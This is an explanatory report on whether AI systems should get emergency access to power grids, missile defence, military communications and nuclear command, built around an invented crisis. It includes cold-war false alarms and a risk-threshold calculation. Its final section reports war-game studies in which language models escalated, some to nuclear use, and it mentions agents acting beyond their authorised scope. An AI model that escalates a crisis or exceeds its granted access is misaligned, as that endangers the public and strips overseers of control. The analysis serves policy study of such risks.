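# Giving AI Systems Emergency Access to Military and Critical Infrastructure: Case-by-Case Authorisation and Its Safeguards

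## What access means, and what AI systems already have

An AI system has access to another system when it has the permissions and connections to read from that system, advise the people who run it, or act through it. Governments normally decide on these permissions slowly, through procurement, testing and legal review. In a crisis, officials may come under pressure to decide in minutes, and to connect an AI model to weapons, military communications or power grid controls because people seem too slow to cope. An emergency authorisation is a decision made in these conditions to give a named AI system specified access for a specified purpose and time.

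The following case is invented, and no real country or company stands behind it. Early-warning sensors report what may be incoming missiles. In the same hour a cyberattack is bringing down a regional power grid: breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines and power stations, are opening without orders, and the control-room staff cannot trace the intrusion as fast as it spreads. An AI system from a private supplier already runs on some of the government's networks. Officials get four requests on its behalf:

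- (a) to read the grid's data and advise the control room;
- (b) to operate the grid's breakers for six hours;
- (c) to assign interceptors to the incoming missiles;
- (d) to relay orders on the military network that carries launch commands.

All four requests concern the same AI system, and a tired official could easily grant or refuse them together, even though they are for very different things.

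### The ladder of access

An AI system's access can be divided into five levels. At the lowest level, the system only reads data. At the second, it makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. At the third, it acts only after a person approves each action. At the fourth, it acts unless a person who is watching stops it. At the highest level, it acts alone.

The upper part of the ladder involves write access, which is permission to change a system's state, for example by opening a breaker or assigning an interceptor. Military writers describe this part by the person's role. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can stop the system, and out of the loop if they take no part once the system is running.

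Engineers can build "act after approval" in two ways. In the first, an operator carries out the AI system's proposal by hand, so the AI never gets write access. In the second, the AI has write access, but software holds each command until someone approves it. The second design already includes the connections, credentials and command formats the AI would need to act alone, and only a setting requires human approval. In an emergency, operators who have to approve hundreds of commands an hour will be tempted to change that setting.

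Some weapons have had such a setting for about forty years. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activated that mode. These systems are a precedent for request (c), but a much narrower one, because they did only one job and relied on expert systems, software that applies rules written by specialists.

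Requests (b), (c) and (d) do not specify the rung. "Operate breakers for six hours" could mean that an operator confirms every switching move, or that nobody is in the control room. Before anyone can judge such a request, somebody has to specify the rung and the scope, which covers the actions allowed, the targets and systems involved, and the duration.

### Grids, interceptors, communications and launch

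The breakers in request (b) are controlled by operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids, pipelines and water plants. Unlike an error in office software, which spoils a file, an error in operational technology can move a machine.

Request (d) extends to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control: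 managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and force direction, which means carrying out those decisions. He also points out that the boundaries of NC3 are hard to define. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary networks and sensors feed into them or could.

| System | How fast events move | What people can undo | Worst outcome |
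|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid (a, b) | Failures spread in seconds; restarting takes hours or days | Staff can close a breaker again, but cannot quickly replace a wrecked transformer | A long regional blackout, with deaths |
| Missile defence (c) | Minutes from warning to impact, and seconds for some engagements | Nothing after a hit; a spent interceptor is gone | A downed airliner, or an empty launcher when the next missile comes |
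| Military communications (d) | Seconds | A sender can correct a message if the correction arrives before the recipient acts | A false, altered or missing order to nuclear forces |
| Nuclear launch | Minutes in some scenarios, days or weeks in others | Nothing after launch | Nuclear war |

The most dangerous decisions in this table are not always the most urgent. Missile defence allows very little time for decisions, and armed forces accepted automatic engagement for it decades ago. A nuclear launch has by far the worst outcome, but the time available to decide varies enormously. Shanahan writes that leaders may have only minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario (firing before the enemy's missiles land), but days or weeks to deliberate in others.

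Time limits also reduce the possible damage more for some requests than for others. A six-hour limit on request (b) prevents a good part of it, because staff can afterwards close most of the breakers and restart whatever lost power. The same limit prevents much less on request (c), because one wrong assignment in the second minute can bring down an airliner, which can't be reversed when access ends.

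Request (d) is probably the most dangerous of the four, although it sounds the most clerical. A system that relays orders makes no decisions about war, but it can delay, drop or garble those orders or deliver them to the wrong unit, and on this network each of those faults is a fault in how forces are directed. Missing messages are as worrying as false ones, because a crew can't obey an order to stand down that it never receives.

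Even request (a), which involves no write access, carries some risk. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he considers especially dangerous when time is short and stress is high. He adds that people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events. In the invented case, the data that the AI system reads may also be false, because the attackers are inside the grid's computers.

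### The Iran campaign and the new targeting doctrine

Most of the public evidence on how much access AI systems have comes from the United States and consists of official statements and press reports about unpublished papers. Other countries have comparable systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments, most of them for targeting.

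The fullest official account concerns Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that two platforms, Maven Smart System and War Data Platform, had within weeks enabled US forces to hit more than 13,000 targets. He claimed that they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement, he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different measurements, but he explains neither, and his own office runs both platforms. The spread of Maven is better documented. Stanley counted more than 50,000 users. Every US combatant command already had the system when a memo from the deputy defence secretary set out plans to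 give it stable funding as a formal programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On the ladder, such a system mostly reads and recommends. It gathers sensor reports, imagery and logistics data, identifies likely threats and suggests which unit could deal with them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that it can also automate the steps that follow a decision. For example, software could write target assignments or execution orders in the right format and transmit them to the units concerned. The two authors are describing a class of system, and Maven may not do all of this today. This function is a conventional counterpart of request (d), because a person makes the decision and the machine transmits the order.

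Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes him and reports his count of more than 5,500 targets hit by that date. That is roughly 450 to 500 a day, or one every three minutes around the clock. Many officers share the work, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, so the rate doesn't prove that anyone approved strikes carelessly. But outsiders can learn little from the assurance that a human decides unless they also know how many minutes each person had to do so.

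Cooper did not name the AI tools. At the time, only press reports linked Maven and Claude to the campaign. Claude is made by Anthropic, which was then in open dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use. Stanley's testimony has since confirmed Maven's role, but the evidence for Claude's is still only press reports. AI agents are AI models set up to pursue tasks through a series of actions with software tools, and their number is a poor guide to how much access they have. Stanley gives a figure of over 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, but his examples of their work are searching the US Code and answering questions about the law of armed conflict.

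Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, is closer to the fighting. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The launch announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Chief Digital and AI Office's website describes the project as ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The two descriptions are compatible if the agents only pass along what a commander has chosen, but not if the agents do the choosing. An outsider cannot observe where the boundary between those two roles lies.

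The clearest sign of where planners expect to go is an unpublished revision of the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US armed forces determine what to fire at. The military approved the revision in April 2026. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from today's practice, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ladder, that is a move towards acting unless stopped. According to another passage, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which would be the top rung.

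The same revision also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It adds material on limiting harm to civilians, which the military approved weeks after announcing an investigation into a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The revision calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply any.

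When asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter is about future ones. The phrase "critical operational decisions" also leaves open the possibility that no human is in the loop for less critical ones. The chapter is a forecast and authorises nothing by itself. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", still applied after the revision. But an official who receives request (c) in an emergency can now find, in approved doctrine, the idea that AI may one day need to act first.

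There is also some reason to check official assurances against practice. A congressional watchdog reported in October that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, and officials have admitted this, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

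On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a new headquarters, US Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not exist yet and would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November with the timetable: talks with Congress about the command's authorities by the end of December, a commander proposed to the president by 7 January 2027, and initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs legislation, but according to the memo, if none is passed, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

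The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with inexpensive ones. The mission suggests less about machine decision-making than the command's name does. That wording doesn't move any weapon up the ladder, because an unmanned aircraft can still have a pilot at a screen approving every shot. An indirect effect is more likely. If the command succeeds, US forces will operate far more machines per person, and it will be harder to find enough people to approve each action separately.

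### Military networks and power grids

The best-documented use of AI agents in running infrastructure is on a military communications network. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for narrow jobs such as data engineering, and by October it had mapped out a whole cyber protection team made of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the procedure in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check and retrain them, and over time let them work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He also said that, so far, none of the agents had strayed. This is the command's own assessment of a programme about six months old.

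Eubank's remarks show how loosely people use the loop terms. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that all work currently has a human in the loop. He also describes agent teams that check in with the human team daily, while people look over their work. A daily review is a useful safeguard, but it is not the same as approving each action, and an agent can do a great deal on a network in a day. If the daily review is the main check, the human is on the loop at best. Eubank may well have stricter controls in mind for the more dangerous tasks. For each one, his staff ask whether to let the agent do it alone or have a person check.

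Power companies have mostly stayed lower on the ladder. Tata Power in India uses machine learning to warn engineers of equipment trouble weeks or months before a failure, and the engineers then decide what to repair, according to ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs*, an enthusiastic industry-written article that should be read with some caution. In the United States, the Department of Energy is funding AI tools that would work nearer to the controls, helping to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the department's laboratories, has partnered with Amazon to try out such tools in a test control centre. The scenarios include hurricanes, wildfire shutoffs and cyberattacks, so the work comes very close to request (a). In its announcement,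 PNNL acknowledges that large language models produce errors, and its researchers are therefore looking at systems that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics. Their stated aims include augmenting human oversight but not giving AI control of the breakers.

Power grids already contain many devices that act without human approval. Protective relays trip breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault, and nobody would want them to wait for a person. But each relay follows a fixed rule about the current or voltage at its own location, so engineers can predict what it will do. Request (b) would let one general-purpose system choose which breakers to open across a whole region, during an attack that no one had rehearsed.

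### Nuclear forces

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal nuclear decision-making, but he considered indirect use, through neighbouring systems, all but certain. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI in the nuclear chain of command in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI is for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also noted that in November 2024 China joined the United States in publicly agreeing that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. These are informed opinions about a largely secret field, and nuclear AI could quickly become a higher priority in a crisis.

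The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* takes a more alarmed view. Drawing on contracts and commanders' statements, it argues that the danger lies in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they fly, by cyberattack, sabotage or a first strike. AI that predicts launches would inform those operations without having access to launch controls. The article singles out Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million Air Force contract, whose software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 (78 per cent) proved accurate. That rate means little without information on how hard the predictions were or what the wrong ones concerned. The article does not establish that such software has entered the nuclear chain of command. It still raises a concern close to Shanahan's, that a system with no write access could help persuade a president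 that an attack is coming.

Scharre and Depp do name one use inside the nuclear enterprise, cybersecurity for NC3, which is directly relevant to request (d). A tool that flags a suspected intruder for a technician only reads and recommends, but one that cuts the connection itself has write access to the network that carries launch commands. If it misidentifies an intruder, it may cut off a legitimate sender.

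## The argument for granting access in an emergency

A request for emergency access usually asks officials to move an AI system a step further up the ladder. The argument for taking that step has four premises:

1. The threat is real, and it moves faster than people can respond.
2. The AI system would do better than the people available.
3. Officials can limit the access and end it.
4. Refusing would cost more than granting.

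All four have to hold for the same request. In the hypothetical case, officials may have good evidence that the attack on the grid is real but almost none that the missiles are. That evidence would strengthen the argument for letting the AI system operate breakers, but not for letting it assign interceptors or relay launch orders.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, briefly made the argument in March 2026. In a podcast covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagined that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, and an autonomous shot would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that autonomously shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping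 soldiers.

Michael had put a similar case to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in December 2025. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence. A defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the missile as an intercontinental ballistic missile instead of a hypersonic one. The type of missile matters because it determines how long anyone has to decide.

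### How fast the threats move

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. Phillips notes in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* that a missile from a submarine may arrive within ten minutes of detection. Detection and assessment use up part of that time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by former defense secretary Robert Gates, which gives a president three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

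Interceptors have far less time if they must hit a missile in its boost phase, while its motors are still burning. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) puts this phase at two to five minutes, followed by 20 to 30 minutes of coasting through space and less than a minute of re-entry. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) explains that a space-based interceptor loses the bright infrared signal it uses to find its target when the burn ends. In its modelling of two North Korean missiles, the American Physical Society (2025) assumed burn times of 289 seconds for the liquid-fuelled one and 170 seconds for the solid-fuelled one.

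According to *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract in the American Physical Society's meeting archive, a defence probably could not fire, even automatically, until 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled missile ignites. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to tell whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack path. Against the 170-second missile, that leaves 95 seconds for the interceptor's flight, and an officer who takes 30 seconds to approve the shot uses almost a third of them. More interceptors in orbit would make up for some of the lost time, but even with only 30 seconds for assessment, the abstract's estimate is already 4,000 interceptors to defend the continental United States against a single solid-fuelled missile.

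Power grids can collapse faster still. A grid's frequency drops when generation falls short of demand, and if it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. In South Australia on 28 September 2016, storm damage to power lines led wind farms to cut output by 456 megawatts in under seven seconds. The overloaded link to the neighbouring state tripped less than a second later, and frequency then fell too fast for automatic load shedding to prevent a collapse, according to the Australian Energy Market Operator's investigation.

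These times support automation more strongly than emergency authorisation. Officials who need ten minutes to consider a request cannot authorise access in time to stop something that is over in 95 seconds. Defending against the fastest threats requires decisions and equipment to be in place beforehand, and a fixed automatic rule is enough for many of them. But a crisis can last for hours even when each event in it lasts seconds. In the invented case, the intruder may keep opening breakers all night, and a second salvo of missiles may follow the first. Premise 1 is most convincing for crises that leave time to authorise access but consist of events too quick for people to handle individually.

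An adversary with faster systems would make such crises more common. Michael wants more autonomy for armed drones and underwater vehicles partly because China could build the same. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) notes that China's official plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035 includes "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies. If enemy drones can pick new targets every few seconds, a defence that waits for a person to approve each response will probably lose. This argument is serious for drone swarms and network intrusions but much weaker for ballistic missiles, which take half an hour to arrive however quickly the enemy decided to fire them. A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike also doesn't have to respond immediately. Matching an enemy's speed carries risks too. The paper warns that leaning too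 heavily on AI in military decisions risks unintended clashes and leaves less room for diplomacy.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Premise 1 also requires the threat to be real, and nuclear warning systems have reported attacks that weren't.

On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack appeared on the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings. The computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres, as they would a real one. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

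Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed discrepancies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers concluded that the attack was false. In Gates's better-known story, the national security adviser was woken at 3 a.m. and came within a minute of calling Carter. This is hard to reconcile with Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, which puts the start of the alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

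Seven months later, a faulty chip worth 46 cents caused a false alarm. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. The same fault recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

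The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. One satellite reported a launch from Montana, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds had reflected sunlight straight into its sensors (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2001). The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning instead of the 15 that ground radars allowed, so waiting for the radars meant giving up the extra time. Petrov judged the alarm false in under five minutes. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also knew that the system had flaws, and *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) reports that he relied on the ground radars too, which showed no attack.

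Doubt and a few minutes' delay helped in all three years, though people can easily overstate how close the world came to war. Hart and Goldwater flatly denied that the United States had been near to launching anything in June 1980, and they called the bomber alert prudent. The American officers also depended on machines, using satellites and radars to prove their own computers wrong. Petrov's reasoning was partly lucky. Forden points out that the Soviet Union might have fired if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches. In 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because US–Soviet tensions were low. Officials deciding on emergency access would not have that advantage.

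### Why most alarms about a rare attack are false

A very good warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it gives an alarm, if the thing it looks for hardly ever happens. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. Take these invented figures:

- on any given day, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000;
- if there is an attack, the system detects it 99% of the time;
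- on a day without an attack, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one should expect one attack, which the system will almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. So only about one alarm in 101 is real. In full:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

The historical record is similar. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences of US command posts between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went to the next level, which brings in more senior officers, and none of the four was an attack.

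In a crisis, an attack is more likely even before any alarm sounds. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the same alarm is right about half the time. This is a fair reason to act on warnings during a crisis, but the false-alarm rate may rise too, because forces move about more and officers are quicker to see a threat in an ambiguous signal.

Checking an alarm with a second sensor changes the estimated chance of a real attack far more than improving the first sensor would. Suppose that a radar with the same error rates checks the satellite's alarm in the original example. If the radar also detects missiles, the chance of a real attack rises from 1% to about 91%. If it detects nothing, the chance drops to about 1 in 10,000. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently. In 1979 several command centres displayed the same false attack because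 one computer had sent it to all of them, and in 1983 one satellite produced all five false launch reports. Similarly, an AI system's agreement with the operators adds little evidence if it reads the same feed as they do.

### Whether the AI system would do better

For premise 2, AI should be compared with the people on duty, who may be few, tired and swamped with data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes several ways AI could help them. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. During the June 1980 alarms, a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data could have found the mismatch in a second. People needed two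 or three minutes, according to an estimate in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown 1980).

Engineers tried a simple version. After the alarm of 3 June, they installed an automatic check to stop false data from going out, but it failed three days later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). They had written the check in a hurry for a fault they did not yet understand, and people would probably set up an AI system the same way in an emergency.

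Some people who want humans to make nuclear launch decisions still want AI in the warning system. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, calls it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether. He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection, but would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president.

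The main objection is that the data may not contain the information needed for the hardest judgements in a crisis. Agahi accepts that AI may be good at detecting launches but doubts that it can judge whether a launch is a threat, since this depends on politics. Petrov had helped to maintain the satellite system's software and knew that his superiors had put it into service before it was ready, a fact that would not have appeared in the sensor data. Shanahan considered the large language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions. Anthropic, itself a supplier of AI systems, argued in its dispute with the Pentagon that leading systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

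Supporters can answer that no human crew has practice with a real nuclear attack either, and that models keep improving. Comparing people and AI systems on the same task under realistic pressure would settle the matter. The next section covers the evidence from simulated crises. Even if the AI system performs better, most of the help Agahi describes requires only permission to read data, so it supports request (a) much better than the other three.

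### Whether the access would stay limited

The best argument for premise 3 is that engineers can make access quite narrow. They can give the AI system credentials that expire after six hours, a list of 40 breakers it may operate, and a cap on how many it may open per minute. If separate equipment enforces these limits, they do not depend on the AI system's good behaviour. Michael says the Pentagon is working on procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk.

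Limits written as instructions to the AI system itself deserve less trust. Shanahan expects it to be far harder to enforce what AI agents must not do than to direct them towards a task. Time is also a problem, because somebody has to choose the 40 breakers and test the cap while the grid is failing, and may get them wrong.

Ending an AI system's access may not stop what the system has started. On 3 June 1980, officers at the Pentagon called a conference of senior officers, mainly to end the confusion and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But the call automatically triggered other preparations, and the US Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. That flight did no harm, but if an AI system had already reassigned interceptors or passed on orders, other units might keep acting on those instructions after its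 access had ended.

A supporter of emergency access can accept all this and ask for better preparation, with limits that engineers have built and rehearsed in peacetime and a list of actions that must stop when the access ends. Later sections cover how such conditions might work and whether governments let temporary powers lapse in practice.

### The cost of refusing

A decision to refuse access can also lead to deaths. If a hospital's generators run out of fuel during a blackout that the AI system would have prevented, the officials who refused access share responsibility for any deaths. The same reasoning applies to Michael's example of the sleeping soldiers. If they were killed in a drone attack that a laser could have stopped, a ban on autonomous defence would be hard to justify to their families.

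How much weight this carries depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the threat is real;
- g is the gain, meaning how much the access raises the chance of averting the loss if the threat is real;
- L is the size of that loss;
- m is the chance that the AI system itself does grave harm;
- H is the size of that harm, in the same units as L.

Let f be the chance that people working alone would fail to avert a real threat. If officials refuse, the expected loss is p × f × L. If they grant access, the chance of failure falls to f − g, but the system may do harm of its own, so the expected loss is p × (f − g) × L + m × H. Granting is better when the second figure is smaller than the first. The terms with f cancel out, which leaves a break-even test. Officials should grant the access only if

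p × g × L > m × H.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let p = 0.2, g = 0.3 and L = 100. The left side is then 6. If the request is for grid control and the worst harm the system could do is half as bad as the loss it might avert (H = 50), then m must be below 6 ÷ 50, or 12%. If the request involves launching nuclear weapons and H = 1,000, m must be below 0.6%. With p at 1%, as in the Bayes example, both limits become 20 times stricter:

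| Chance that the threat is real | Highest tolerable m, grid control (H = 50) | Highest tolerable m, launch (H = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

These limits also indicate how much testing officials would need to have seen. By a common statistical rule of thumb, about 25 trials without a serious failure are enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 12%. The same confidence that it is below 0.6% requires about 500 such trials, all similar enough to the real emergency to be valid evidence. A utility could run 25 realistic exercises before a crisis, but nobody has a way to run 500 realistic rehearsals of nuclear war.

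The gain g is the improvement over what people would manage otherwise, and they could otherwise have the AI system's advice. Comparing full control with no AI at all will therefore nearly always overstate g. Suppose read-only access already provides 0.25 of the 0.3. Letting the system operate the breakers then adds only 0.05, the left side shrinks from 6 to 1, and the tolerable extra risk falls from 12% to 2%. Officials should run the test separately for each higher level of access.

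The test also explains why some responses to doubtful alarms are sensible. Starting a bomber's engines does almost no harm, so even a 1% chance of attack can justify it. US doctrine for regional missile warning similarly accepts possible false warnings in return for time to alert (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Still, H should include what an adversary might do on seeing the response. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following year, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, then another American one, and so on. One official would not assure them that it couldn't, according to the National Security Archive.

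### What the test leaves out

In a real emergency nobody knows p, g or m. Officials can only guess at them, and changing p from 1% to 20% is enough to reverse the answer. It is safer for officials to work out how low the chance of the AI system doing grave harm would have to be to justify access, then ask whether anyone has evidence that it is that low. For request (d), I doubt that anyone would.

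The test also assumes that the decision must be made immediately, although waiting is often an option. If p is 20%, a check by an independent radar like the one in the Bayes example would either raise it to more than 99% or lower it to about 0.25%. The tolerable risk for grid control would then be about 60% or 0.15%, which would make the decision much easier. But a minute's wait during a missile's boost phase amounts to a refusal, while on the grid it may mean losing a few more substations. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command decided that a short wait was usually worthwhile and required its duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

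The formula also leaves out precedent, because it covers a single grant, and grants can add up. In Michael's account of his talks with Anthropic, two narrow and defensible cases led to a demand for nearly everything. The company offered one exception when he described the hypersonic missile and another when he described a drone swarm. He then concluded that exceptions could not work, since he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use". Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

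Deliberate deception undermines the calculation most. In the Bayes example, false alarms are accidents that happen at a steady rate, but an attacker can stage one on a chosen day and on several sensors at once. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate statements by political or military leaders, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts warning indicators. In the invented case, whoever is inside the grid's computers may want officials to give control of the breakers to an AI system that reads falsified data. If so, the apparent threat is less likely to be real and the AI system is more likely to do harm, and both weaken the case for granting access.

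An attacker could also stage false alarms until officials stop believing them, and then strike. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't protect officials, who need to verify alarms through a channel the attacker cannot reach. On the grid, that might be an engineer at a substation with a separate telephone line. The Pentagon took a similar approach in 1980, keeping special voice circuits open between the command centres at all times so that officers could ask one another what was on their screens.

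## How AI models behave in simulated crises and under set limits

Premise 2 of the argument for access depends on an AI system's judgement, and premise 3 depends partly on whether the system stays within its scope. A system with good judgement might handle a grid emergency well but open breakers it wasn't authorised to open, while one that obeys every limit might still advise a president to launch a disastrous strike. Researchers have studied judgement mostly through simulated crises in which a language model plays or advises a national leader. The evidence on scope comes mostly from tests of AI agents' hacking skills, and several of those tests went wrong in 2026.

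### The first war games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which copies of one language model controlled eight invented countries, choosing among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in that study were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear use. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. An optimistic reading is that better training would solve the problem.

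In the same year, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Later researchers tested newer ones, let them play longer games against each other, and asked the same question many times. They found that models differ greatly and that a well-trained model's restraint can depend on how the crisis is set up.

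### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to tactical nuclear strikes and all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers ranking them. An accident rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with an option one to three steps more extreme.

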